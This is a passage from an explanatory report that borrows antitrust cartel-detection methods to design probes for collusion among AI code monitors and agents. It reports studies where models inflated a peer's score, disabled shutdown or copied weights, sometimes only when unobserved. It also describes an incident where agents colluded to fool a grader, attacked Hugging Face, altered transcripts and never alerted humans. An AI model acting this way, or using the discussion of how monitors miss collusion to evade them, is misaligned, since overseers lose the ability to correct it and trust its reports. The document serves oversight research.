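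*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model may protect another without a bribe or threat. The researchers tested eight models from six developers, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, a model scored 20 pieces of work by another AI system, its "peer". The work was bad enough to fail, and the company would retire the peer if the score was too low. In other scenarios, the model managed a server that held the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a model.

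Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention peer preservation (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The models learned about the peer from notes on past cooperation, which in some versions they came across during the task. All eight models protected the peer, for example by inflating its score, disabling the shutdown process or copying its weights to another server. They protected even peers that the notes described as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative ones more often, in up to 99% of runs. Some models inflated the score only when they believed that nobody was watching.

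A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), tested five of the models and found the same tendency to favour cooperative peers in most scenarios. The exact rates are less certain. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime.

The replication also examined the written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, in runs where it protected the peer. According to an AI classifier, the model noted the conflict with its instructions and justified its behaviour in 99% of these runs. If the classifier is right, the model did not protect the peer by mistake. A monitor that inflated a score after noting the same kind of conflict would meet the first condition for collusion, which is recognising the violation.

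Another result makes solidarity among AI systems a less likely explanation. The replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept everything else the same. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI. The replication did not identify the cause, but the models may be reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with, or may give other AI systems the moral standing of a person.

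In a separate experiment with four models, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that some overrode a shutdown decision, some refused to take part and some complied fully. An open refusal inconveniences the operator but isn't collusion, because the operator can see it.

Much more is at stake in these scenarios than in ordinary code review, where monitor A usually has no reason to believe that flagging a change would end the agent's existence. An operator can keep it that way by removing the agent's name, its history with A and any mention of what happens to agents that fail. If A's sympathy depends on that information, removing it should make A's verdicts more accurate.

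### The Hugging Face incident

In a case from July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a much larger scale, outside an experiment on loyalty. The agents were taking a test and none of them was a monitor, so the case is evidence about what can keep a group of AI systems cooperating, but only indirect evidence about monitors.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and intended each to work alone. Many exercises were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They report that about 1,200 agents found each other on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They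 found that most of the activity concerned ways to fool the program that the agents thought would grade them. About 700 agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how this grader worked.

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own exercise but would give the others useful information. Some looked for volunteers among agents with little of their working budget left. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after others urged it to.

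The cartel model doesn't explain this well. An agent whose run is about to end has no future profits to lose, so its δ is zero and it should act in its own interest. In some of their written reasoning, the agents instead mentioned helping their "peers" or the "collective", which fits a shared goal better.

But the sacrifices were often smaller than they appear. Many volunteers believed that the grader would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt because it decided that the risk to its exercise outweighed the small amount the others would learn. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak and found that 97 wanted information about the grader, while only 21 mentioned helping peers, empowering the group or returning favours. Most agents may therefore have cooperated because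 they all had the same problem, and might have stopped if their interests had diverged. Training could be another cause, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings.

None of the agents alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered reporting the attack, although many recognised that it was outside their task. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

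The agents sometimes restrained each other. One considered the attack malicious and refused to join. When another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use, a fellow agent objected, and the first dropped the idea. But the attack continued because it didn't require every agent to take part.

The investigation itself came closer to the problem of an untrustworthy monitor. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lies, but found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Some agents had also altered parts of their own transcripts.

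### The case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued for building AI services from many specialised systems, expects collusion among AI systems to be easy to prevent. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he lists conditions that help colluders: there are few of them, they are similar, they communicate freely, they interact repeatedly and can see each other's actions, and the plan survives if some refuse to join. An operator can reverse each condition. It can use many different systems with opposing tasks, limit the information that passes between them, and arrange the work so that a single honest critic can expose a bad answer. Drexler adds that developers have a practical reason to build systems this way, because competing proposals and independent critics also improve quality.

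The cartel condition supports the point about the number of colluders. If n firms share a profit equally, a firm that cheats can take all of it for one period, but competition then reduces every firm's profit to zero. For collusion to last, δ must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. With more firms, each has a smaller share and so gains more by cheating.

About 1,200 agents cooperated in the Hugging Face incident, so large numbers alone don't prevent collusion. But the incident met nearly all of Drexler's other conditions for successful collusion. About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, they could communicate freely once they had found the board, and the attack could go ahead without those who refused. The incident therefore doesn't show whether diverse systems that communicate very little would collude.

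The peer-preservation results are a more serious problem for Drexler's argument, which depends on diversity. Buying monitors from different companies may not provide enough of it, because models from six developers all protected their peers. If different companies' training methods produce similar sympathies, their monitors may share a reason to cover for an agent, just as they may share blind spots.

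With only two monitors, the operator should pay particular attention to what happens when they disagree. If staff check only changes that both monitors flag, either monitor can protect the agent by not flagging a violation. If one flag is enough to trigger a check, both monitors must approve the violation for it to get through. Suppose each monitor has an independent 20% chance of flagging a violation that it is inclined to hide. If one flag is enough, two monitors would expose the violation 36% of the time, and ten would expose it 89% of the time. If all ten were copies that always made the same decision, the figure would stay at 20%.

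### Leniency and the race to confess

Leniency programmes try to tempt firms to defect from cartels that would otherwise be stable. Under US policy, the first firm to confess receives amnesty from criminal prosecution. In the European truck cartel, MAN escaped its fine entirely, and Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received reductions that depended on when they came forward and how much they helped.

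A simple example shows how this can break up a cartel. Suppose that two firms expect to earn another 30 each from collusion. If neither confesses, there is a 20% chance that the authority catches them and fines each firm 100, so silence is worth 30 − 20 = 10. A firm that confesses alone pays nothing but loses its future cartel profits, and its partner pays 100. If both confess, each has an equal chance of being first, so the expected fine is 50. The payoffs for firm A are:

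| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 10 | −100 |
| A confesses | 0 | −50 |

If A is certain that B will stay silent, A should stay silent too. But if A thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that B will confess, confessing is better. B can make the same calculation and knows that A can. A small doubt can therefore set off a race to confess, even though both firms would have preferred to stay silent.

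It is hard to measure how well leniency works, because nobody can count the cartels that authorities never find. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied its effects indirectly by analysing two decades of US cartel prosecutions. The pattern of cases was consistent with leniency both exposing existing cartels and discouraging new ones.

Banerjee (2023) has proposed a version for pricing software that requires no confession. As Idowu and colleagues describe this "two stage price drop rule", the authority guarantees a program's revenue if it lowers its price below the collusive level and the others then cut their own prices to punish it. The guarantee removes the threat that held the cartel together. If it raised the petrol station's income after cheating from 5 to 10, the required δ would be (15 − 10) / (15 − 10) = 1, which no firm that discounts the future can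 meet. In theory, all the programs would then hurry to cut their prices, none would punish another, and the authority would never have to pay.

An operator could offer monitors something similar by protecting the first to flag a violation from retaliation by the other. This would help only if fear of retaliation was keeping the monitors loyal. No one appears to have published a test of leniency on AI monitors, and several obstacles make it doubtful that the version used for firms would work.

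The most basic problem is that a monitor may have no stake in a penalty. A fine takes money that a firm wants to keep, but a monitor has no money and may not care whether the operator replaces it. The evidence on whether threats affect models is mixed. In one peer-preservation scenario, models that graded honestly only when observed had been warned that the company would retrain or replace them if they disobeyed, so the threat may have affected them. In the market experiments described earlier, telling AI agents that they were being monitored made little difference to how much they colluded. Even a monitor that cares about its future would have to believe that the operator would keep its promise of immunity.

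A related problem, which Idowu and colleagues point out, is that a developer can easily copy, reset or slightly modify an AI system and so erase its record. This is serious on a marketplace where outsiders supply the agents, but an operator that runs its own monitors can keep track of their versions. Even then, a monitor's session may end after a single review, and a penalty that falls on the next session may not influence the current one.

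Copies may also trust each other too much to start a race to confess. Two copies of the same model, given the same information and choice, will probably decide alike. A would then choose between joint silence, worth 10, and joint confession, worth −50. Leniency should therefore work better on monitors that differ, which is another reason for the diversity Drexler recommends.

A confession also has to be verifiable. A cartel member can hand over emails and minutes, while a monitor may offer only its own account of why it approved something. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could file false reports against competitors, or take turns to collude and confess in order to collect the rewards. The operator can reduce this problem by rewarding only reports that point to a specific violation. If A reports that B approved a change that disables the security log, staff can read the change and confirm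 it. They still wouldn't know whether B colluded or made a mistake, but they could fix the log. Staff have time for only 20 checks a week, so this would work only if A made few false reports.

Finally, a monitor can't confess to collusion it doesn't recognise. Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high by trial and error may have no concept of an agreement. Language models are better able to recognise collusion, since many of those in the peer-preservation and Hugging Face cases wrote that they were acting against their instructions.

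Even if penalties and rewards have no effect, an operator can make reporting easy. The few Hugging Face agents that thought about alerting someone saw no obvious way to do it or did not consider it their job. An operator could tell each monitor that reporting other AI systems is part of its task and give it a direct channel to the staff. The operator could then test the channel by planting a message in the shared log that invites A to approve a violation and checking whether A reports the invitation.

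## Deviation probes

Two firms may keep prices steadily high because each fears retaliation for charging less, or because neither has ever tried charging less. A deviation probe is meant to distinguish these cases by forcing one firm to change its behaviour. The probe is hard to run on real companies but easy to run on pricing programs and AI monitors, so it seems the easiest antitrust tool to borrow. But recent work on pricing programs shows that its results are easy to misread.

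### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues (2020) made this test standard in research on pricing programs. In their simulation, two programs sell similar products, and in each period both simultaneously pick their own price from 15 options. Competition would produce a price of about 1.47, while a single owner of both products would charge about 1.93. Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations.

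The programs use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table with one entry, Q, for every price in every situation. The entry estimates the total profit that would follow from choosing that price there. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

Here α is the weight given to new experience (0.15 in this setting) and δ is the discount factor (0.95). Early on, a program often tries prices at random. Later it nearly always picks the price with the highest Q.

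The forced price cut then works as follows:

1. Train two programs together until their prices settle.
2. Freeze both, so that they stop learning and stop trying random prices.
3. Force one of them, for a single period, to charge the price that would earn it the most if the rival kept its own price unchanged.
4. Release it and record both prices over the following periods.
5. Compare its discounted profits with what it would have earned without the cut.

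Calvano and colleagues found that when one program undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too. Both prices stayed low for a few periods and then climbed back to their old level, and the program that started the price war usually lost more in it than it had gained by undercutting. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to reward cooperation and punish cheating. This worried competition authorities because high prices alone could result from poor programming, whereas cartels use retaliation to keep their members from undercutting each other.

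Later researchers adopted the test, sometimes in a shorter form. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) forces one program to cut its price to the competitive level and counts any price cut by the other within five steps as evidence of cooperation.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, applied the profit comparison to a newer kind of neural-network pricing program that can choose any price within a range. After 50,000 periods, 36% of the forced price cuts were unprofitable. But the figure was about 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. Undercutting the competitive price is unprofitable even if nobody punishes it, so an unprofitable cut is evidence of punishment only if prices were high to begin with.

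### What the rival's reaction shows

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs and then checked whether the reaction really was a punishment. They measured collusion with an index:

collusion index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

The index is 0 if the programs charge competitive prices and 1 if they charge the monopoly price, which is what a single owner would charge. The trained pairs averaged 0.669, so their prices were about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

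The researchers reproduced the original result. After a forced cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both prices later returned to their old pattern. They then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, which does the rival no harm. The rival's price still fell in 960 pairs, and the same recovery followed. Epivent and Lambin had already reported this in the same setting.

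A rule that punishes every departure from the agreed price, in either direction, would also produce this pattern, so the result doesn't rule out punishment. But the researchers found a simpler explanation for the recovery. Two frozen programs always react to the same pair of prices in the same way, so each of the 225 situations leads to exactly one next situation. Play must therefore end up in a loop, which may be a single pair of prices repeated forever. In 914 pairs of programs, all 225 situations led to the same loop, so prices would return to it after any disturbance.

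Training made prices return faster and more reliably. When the researchers filled the tables with random numbers instead, prices returned in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, and took about 14 periods rather than 5. But neither the speed nor the reliability of the return shows that the programs are responding to cheating.

Another check used a scripted rival that charged a high price until someone undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. A program that had learned to avoid threatened punishment should have cooperated with this rival. Instead, 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods and never cooperated again. The researchers could write working punishment rules into the same tables by hand, so the table format wasn't the obstacle.

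The most damaging result is that cheating could be profitable. The standard forced cut, which lasts one period before the program returns to its old behaviour, was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, it earned 0.035 more in the first period but 0.208 less in the periods that followed. But a threat deters cheating only if it makes even the best way to cheat unprofitable. Since a frozen rival's reactions are known in advance, the researchers could calculate the best plan against it exactly. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than continuing to cooperate. The programs had never found it because they had almost stopped experimenting by the time their prices settled.

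The researchers also paired frozen programs from different training runs, which had never interacted, and the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so a mismatch in price levels can't explain the drop. Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test but let the programs keep learning. Profits fell from 85% of the possible gain from collusion to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

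The forced price cut therefore shows only that a program's price depends on recent prices and that the pair returns to its old pattern when disturbed. It doesn't show that either program punishes cheating, or that the threat of punishment keeps prices high. The swap shows that the coordination depends on the particular pair, since neither program could reproduce it with a new partner. These results don't make the high prices less harmful to buyers.

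These findings come from one simulated market and a very simple kind of program. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under rules closer to the original study's, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, also found no credible threats (threats worth carrying out) between trained pricing programs. But they showed that collusion can still be rational. If two firms with equal costs can choose which trained program to use and how it adapts, they may both do best with choices that lead to high prices.

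More advanced programs may learn real punishment. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) studied pairs of neural-network traders that each had to sell a holding of the same asset within ten periods. Selling quickly lowers the price for both, and the traders learned to hold back at first. The researchers then forced one trader to open with the first step of a plan that would be profitable if the other didn't react. The second trader responded by selling faster, which cost the first trader more than it had gained in all ten pairs. The second trader could have earned more with a gentler response, so it doesn't seem to have been only protecting its own profit, although it may have failed to learn the best reply.

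This is better evidence of deterrence than a falling price, because the researchers compared the same forced trade with and without the reaction. But they tested only one deviation and didn't swap partners, so their results don't show whether a better plan would have escaped punishment or whether the traders would have punished a stranger.

### Retraining one side

Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) proposed a test in which a program searches for a profitable deviation by itself. Courthoud trained two programs together, froze one, and made the other start exploring again. If the frozen program was charging a high price, the retrained one learned to exploit it and earned more. As a control, he repeated the procedure against a rival that always charged the competitive price, and retraining brought no gain.

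Courthoud also tested programs that could see only their own past prices. They still learned to charge high prices, although neither could see the other's cuts and so could not punish them. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival kept its price the same. The program that had made the cut lowered its price again and then returned to the old level, in effect punishing itself. This is another reason not to infer retaliation from the path of prices alone.

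Courthoud treats a gain from retraining as a sign of collusion, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat the same kind of gain as a sign that nothing deters cheating. Both can be right, because two programs can keep prices high without any effective threat against cheating. But Courthoud's test would miss the most stable cartels. In the earlier petrol station example with δ = 0.9, a retrained station would learn that cheating is unprofitable and keep colluding, so the investigator would see no gain, just as under competition. The test can also raise a false alarm, because a firm that charges too much by mistake is just as easy to exploit.

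Courthoud acknowledges that an authority can't realistically order firms to retrain their programs while all their rivals keep theirs unchanged, so he also tested a version that retrains a copy on one firm's records. The copy chose lower prices if the programs had been colluding, but the results were noisier, and in the standard setting its profits were not significantly higher.

### Testing dependence instead of deterrence

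These tests can't be used on monitors without changes, because an agent usually has no way to punish the monitor that checks it. Suppose the operator forces a monitor to flag a change by the coding agent it normally reviews, then watches what the agent does. The agent will probably submit its next change as usual whether or not the two are colluding, so the operator would learn nothing about collusion from the test.

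The definition of collusion requires A's verdicts to depend on the partner. The operator can still test for this by holding the violation constant and changing its source. The designs below are this report's analysis based on the pricing tests, and their figures are invented.

Mutual review is an exception, since two AI systems that check each other's work can retaliate. The operator could force one system to reject the other's work for a day and see whether the other becomes stricter. It should also force the same system to be unusually lenient for a day. If the other system becomes stricter in both cases, it is probably reacting to the disruption rather than retaliating, just as the pricing programs cut their prices after a rise.

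The operator also needs comparisons like those in the pricing audit. Running the probe on monitors with no connection to the partner shows how often an innocent monitor produces a suspicious result. Running it on a monitor the operator has told to cover for the partner shows whether the probe can detect collusion at all. The second comparison is an easy case, because a monitor told to collude may do so more openly than one with its own reasons.

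### Planted violations under two names

The simplest probe shows A the same planted violation under two names. The operator writes a change that switches off a security log, attributes it to the partner in one review and to an unfamiliar agent in another, and keeps everything else identical. Each review is a new conversation, so A can't remember the change from the other review.

Suppose the operator runs 200 reviews in each arm of the test. A flags 92% of the violations when a stranger appears to have written them (184 of 200) but only 71% when its partner does (142 of 200), a difference of 21 percentage points. The standard error estimates how much this difference would typically vary by chance if the operator repeated the test with new violations. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of reviews, it is:

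SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

= √[0.92 × 0.08/200 + 0.71 × 0.29/200] ≈ 0.037

The difference is about 5.6 times its standard error of 3.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 14 to 28 points.

This formula assumes that the two arms contain separate, unrelated violations. If A reviews the same 200 violations under both names, the operator can compare the verdicts pair by pair. Suppose A flags 48 violations only under the stranger's name and 6 only under the partner's. The difference is still 42 out of 200, or 21 points, but the standard error falls to about 3.4 points. The operator can also investigate the 48 cases where A flagged the violation only under the stranger's name.

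The formula can understate the uncertainty if the violations resemble each other. Suppose the operator made the 200 violations by lightly rewriting 20 originals, and A treats all versions of an original alike. The test then has only 20 independent cases per arm, and the standard error rises to about 12 points. A difference of 21 points would be less than two standard errors, which is weak evidence.

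Even a difference that is too large for chance can have innocent causes:

| Innocent explanation | How the operator can check |
|---|---|
| The partner's violations were harder to spot | Use the same violations under both names |
| The partner has a better record, so A expects fewer faults from it | Use only clear violations, which a good record can't excuse |
| The partner has permission to make changes that a stranger may not | Give both names the same permissions |
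| A's instructions tell it to trust the partner | Remove the instructions and repeat the test |
| A is suspicious of everything strangers submit | Compare how often A flags harmless changes under each name |
| A runs on the same model as the partner and favours its own work (self-attribution bias) | Repeat the test with a monitor built on another model |

The partner's record can matter a lot when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a change contains a pattern that is ten times as common in violations as in harmless code. If 4% of a stranger's changes are violations, Bayes' theorem gives a 29% chance that this change is a violation. If only 0.5% of the partner's changes are violations, the chance is about 5%. An honest monitor that flags anything above 20% would flag the stranger's change and approve the partner's identical one. The record should make almost no difference when the violation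 is unmistakable, such as a line that disables the log.

A positive result after these checks shows that A's verdict depends on who is named as the author, but it doesn't show that A recognised the violations it approved. To test that, the operator can ask A, without naming an author, whether each of the 48 changes from the paired test disables a security log, as described earlier. If A mostly answers no, the partner's name may have influenced a judgement that was already uncertain.

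A null result would be a small difference, such as 92% against 90%. The confidence interval would run from about −4 to 8 points, so A could still be covering for its partner in up to about 8 of every 100 violations. The operator would need a much larger test to detect favouritism this rare.

There are other reasons to be careful with a null result. A may not believe the label, or may recognise its partner by coding style and ignore the name. It may also protect strangers as readily as its partner, which would produce a high miss rate in both arms and no gap between them. The operator should look at both rates as well as the gap, and ask the same direct question about violations that A missed under either name.

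Finally, the operator has to plant the violations without making them conspicuous. A normal week has 1,000 changes, of which perhaps 40 are violations. Planting all 400 test violations in one week would raise the share of violations from 4% to 31%, and a monitor that recognised the test might behave differently. Spreading them over 20 weeks would raise the share only to about 6%. The operator must also make sure that no planted violation goes live if A approves it.

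### Partner swaps

A partner swap replaces A's partner with a different agent, so it can reveal collusion that depends on coding style, shared notes or habits the two have developed together. Changing only the partner's name leaves these in place. In a test environment, the operator asks the partner and an unfamiliar agent to produce code changes that contain known violations, and has A review both.

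The two agents may write violations that differ in difficulty, so the operator needs a second monitor, C, that has no connection to either. Suppose the four combinations produce these flag rates, each from 200 violations:

| | Partner's violations | Stranger's violations |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A flags | 71% | 92% |
| Monitor C flags | 83% | 91% |

C's catch rate is also 8 points lower for the partner's violations, so difficulty doesn't explain the other 21 − 8 = 13 points of A's gap. The standard error is about 5 points, because the calculation combines the uncertainty of four rates, so the interval runs from about 3 to 23 points. This is still evidence against A, but it is weaker than the original 21-point gap suggested.

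A positive result shows that some of A's leniency is specific to this partner, but not why. In the pricing swaps, programs coordinated only with the partner they had trained with, yet the audit found no punishment scheme behind the coordination. A may similarly have adapted to how its partner describes changes and learned to accept descriptions that a monitor unfamiliar with the partner would question. The operator would still want to end the arrangement, and rotating monitors might be enough.

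The operator can use the same approach to look for monitor–monitor collusion by replacing B. Suppose A misses 15% of planted violations when it works with B, but only 6% when it works with C. A's verdicts then depend on the other monitor. The innocent explanation is a division of labour, in which A leaves security problems to B because B is good at finding them. The operator can check whether B flagged the violations that A let through. If it did, the pair was working as intended, but if B approved them too, they got past both monitors.

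A null result is informative only if the new partner doesn't share the old partner's conventions. The pricing programs came from separate training runs, and each pair had developed its own way of coordinating. Copies of the same AI model share the same training, so replacing one with another changes very little. If they tend to approve whatever a fellow copy submits, they will still do so after the swap.

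Research on pricing programs supports this concern. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that collusion normally broke down when frozen programs met new partners, because each program had fitted its behaviour too closely to its old partner. But collusion could survive the swap when the programs could react only to their own past prices, because this restriction forced them to learn simpler patterns that also worked with new partners. The researchers conclude that authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their programs. An operator that builds all its monitors and agents on one model has unintentionally coordinated their design.

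The replacement should therefore share as little training as possible with the old partner, although the peer-preservation results suggest that even another developer's model may not be different enough.

Memory can also preserve coordination after a swap. Luo and colleagues gave language-model pricing agents a history of earlier play. Agents with a more collusive history tended to keep colluding or start again, even after a new opponent had taken advantage of them. The operator should clear A's notes and logs before the swap, then compare A's first verdicts with later ones. If A is strict at first and becomes lenient after some weeks, the new pair may be developing its own convention.

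### Retraining a copy of the monitor

Courthoud's test suggests a third probe, in which the operator retrains a copy of A to catch violations and checks whether it outperforms the original by catching ones that A let through. In the pricing version, the retrained program looks for profit that the original left untouched.

The operator first collects planted violations and harmless changes, and sets some of both aside for the final test. It trains the copy on the rest, with the correct verdicts, then tests A and the copy on the held-back changes. Both must get exactly the same information, because extra files or a longer explanation of the rules could also improve the copy's results. The operator should also compare false flags on the harmless changes, because a copy that simply flags more of everything would catch more violations too.

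Suppose A flags 71% of its partner's held-back violations and the copy flags 90%, with no increase in false flags. A then had enough information to catch some of the violations it approved, so missing context can't explain all of its misses. But the copy may have learned a skill during training that A lacked. The operator can partly check this by testing A on the same kinds of violation from strangers. If A catches those, it probably had the skill already. A copy that improves after 20 examples is also more likely to have had the skill before training than one that needs 20,000.

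If the copy does no better than A, the violations may be impossible to spot with the information provided, which would clear A of this suspicion. The training may also have been too short or badly designed. More worryingly, the copy may have inherited A's reason to cover for the partner and give correct verdicts only during training. To guard against this, the operator can train an unrelated model on the same examples. If that model catches the violations and the copy doesn't, the information was sufficient and the problem lies with A's model, although the test can't show whether it is unable or unwilling to catch them.

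This probe is much more practical for an operator than for a competition authority, because the operator controls both the monitor and the agent's output. But it needs planted violations, because ordinary records contain too few confirmed ones. Staff who check 20 changes a week check 1,040 in a year, and if 4% of those are violations, they would find only about 40.

Better results on known violations don't prove that the retrained copy is safe to replace A. Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to collude and found, in *Model Organisms of Collusion*, that correcting the kind of collusion they had caught left some uncaught kinds in place. The operator should therefore keep some kinds of planted violation out of the training and use them to test the copy before it takes over A's work.

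## Outcome screens

An outcome screen needs only a record of what firms or monitors did, whereas a deviation probe requires an investigator to interfere with them. A competition authority can therefore screen thousands of past contracts without the firms noticing. Structural screens flag markets where a cartel could easily form, while behavioural screens flag prices or bids that suggest one already has.

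### Settings that invite collusion

*Screening for Cartels* (Harrington, 2011) lists four market features that favor collusion: few firms, similar products, steady demand and spare capacity. A few firms can reach an agreement more easily than many, and if their products are alike, they mainly have to agree on price. Steady demand makes cheating easier to notice, because a firm that suddenly loses sales can't blame a weak market. With spare capacity, the other firms can sell more at a lower price to punish one that cheats.

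An authority can score each industry on these features and investigate the ones with the highest scores, but most of these industries will probably have no cartel. In *Detecting Cartels*, Harrington (2005) imagines an ideal market for collusion, with two firms, identical products and all the other features. He believes the great majority of such markets still have no cartel, because collusion is rare.

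An operator could score its monitoring setups in the same way, using conditions like those Drexler lists, such as a shared model or a shared log. A high score would be weak evidence of collusion for the reason Harrington gives. But an operator that can't remove these conditions, perhaps because only one model reads the code well enough, can at least use the score to decide which pairs to test first.

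### Results that look collusive

In *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, Harrington and Imhof write that behavioural screens look for three kinds of pattern. A collusive marker is a pattern that fits collusion better than competition. A structural break is an abrupt change, which may occur when a cartel forms or collapses. An anomaly is a pattern that competition can't explain.

The best-known success was accidental, as Harrington (2021) recounts in *Cartel screening is for companies law firms and economic consultancies*. William Christie and Paul Schultz were studying prices on the Nasdaq stock exchange, where dealers quoted in eighths of a dollar, when they noticed that dealers were avoiding odd eighths. This kept the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, when it could have been an eighth.

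Deliberate searches have a poorer record. In the 1970s, the US Department of Justice set up a unit to investigate government auctions in which several firms had submitted identical bids. The unit found no conspiracy in six years, according to *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005). High prices are a more obvious marker of collusion, but an authority usually can't tell whether a price is too high without knowing the firms' costs, which it rarely knows.

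Abrantes-Metz and colleagues therefore looked for a marker that needs only prices. They started with a cartel that had already been exposed, whose members rigged bids to sell frozen seafood to a US military purchasing centre in Philadelphia. For one product, frozen perch, they could also use the price of fresh perch as a measure of cost. They compared the period before reports of an investigation with the period after the cartel had collapsed:

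| Per pound | During the cartel | After the collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $3.54 | $2.97 | −16% |
| Standard deviation of price | $0.078 | $0.283 | +263% |
| Coefficient of variation of price | 0.022 | 0.095 | +332% |
| Average cost | $0.72 | $0.77 | +7% |
| Standard deviation of cost | $0.114 | $0.173 | +52% |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average, so it can be used to compare price variation in cheap and expensive products. It more than quadrupled when the cartel collapsed, while the price level fell by only a sixth. Costs also became more variable, but not nearly enough to explain the increase.

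There are theoretical reasons to expect steady prices in a cartel. Every price change requires a new round of coordination, which takes effort and is risky. A cartel may also pass on only part of each change in costs to avoid making customers suspicious.

The researchers then applied the screen to more than 260 petrol stations in and around Louisville, Kentucky, using prices from 1996 to 2002. They looked for clusters of neighbouring stations with high average prices and unusually little variation, and found none. The highest coefficient of variation was only about one and a half times the lowest. Stations with high prices were mostly on major roads without a close competitor, which could explain their prices without collusion.

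This result could mean that the stations were competing or that the screen missed a cartel. The screen came from a single case involving seafood suppliers, and petrol cartels may behave differently. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues remained unsure whether screening was a good use of an authority's limited resources.

Where this section applies screens to monitors, it reasons by analogy and uses invented figures. An operator could check whether a monitor's results are suspiciously steady. If an average of 40 of the 1,000 weekly changes are violations and monitor A catches 85% of them, it flags about 34 changes a week. By chance, this number should vary with a standard deviation of about 6, so most weeks should fall between 23 and 45. If A flags between 33 and 35 changes every week for twenty weeks, it is probably working to a quota.

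A quota needn't be collusive, though, since someone may have told A to limit its alerts to what the staff can handle. The screen would also miss many colluding monitors, because A could let through one agent's violations without making its weekly total any steadier. Cartel prices are steady because changing them is costly for the cartel, but a colluding monitor has no obvious reason to avoid varying its number of flags.

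### A screen trained on past cartels

A single marker can miss cartels that manipulate bids in another way, so *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2019) combines several. The study uses 584 tenders for road construction and related work in Switzerland, which involved four known cartels. Firms had rigged 299 of these tenders. The other 285 took place after the cartels had collapsed or an investigation had begun, so the study treats them as competitive.

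One of the two most informative markers was the gap between the two lowest bids, divided by the average gap between neighbouring bids. Suppose four firms bid 100, 106, 107 and 108. The gap between the two lowest is 6 and the average gap is about 2.7, so the ratio is 2.25. Bids of 100, 102, 105 and 108 cover the same range, but their ratio is 0.75. A high ratio suggests collusion because a cartel chooses the winner in advance, and the other members have to bid safely above the winner's bid. The other informative marker was the coefficient of variation of the bids, which was lower in rigged tenders, as it had been for perch prices.

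Huber and Imhof trained two methods on part of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different random splits. The first was lasso, a form of regression that reduces or removes the influence of less useful markers. The second was an ensemble, which averaged the predictions of several machine-learning methods. Each method estimated the probability that a tender was rigged and flagged the tender if that probability exceeded a threshold.

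| Method and threshold | Competitive tenders flagged | Rigged tenders missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, 50% | 18% | 14% |
| Ensemble, 50% | 15% | 17% |
| Either method, 70% | About 10% | About 30% |

The stricter threshold reduced false alarms but increased missed cartels by more. Removing the two best markers barely reduced accuracy, because other markers made up for them.

The researchers also trained the methods on three cartels and tested them on the fourth, which is closer to how an authority would use them. The ensemble still classified 85% of tenders correctly, but it flagged 25% of the competitive ones as collusive. When they deliberately mislabelled a random 15% of the tenders, accuracy fell from 84% to about 73%.

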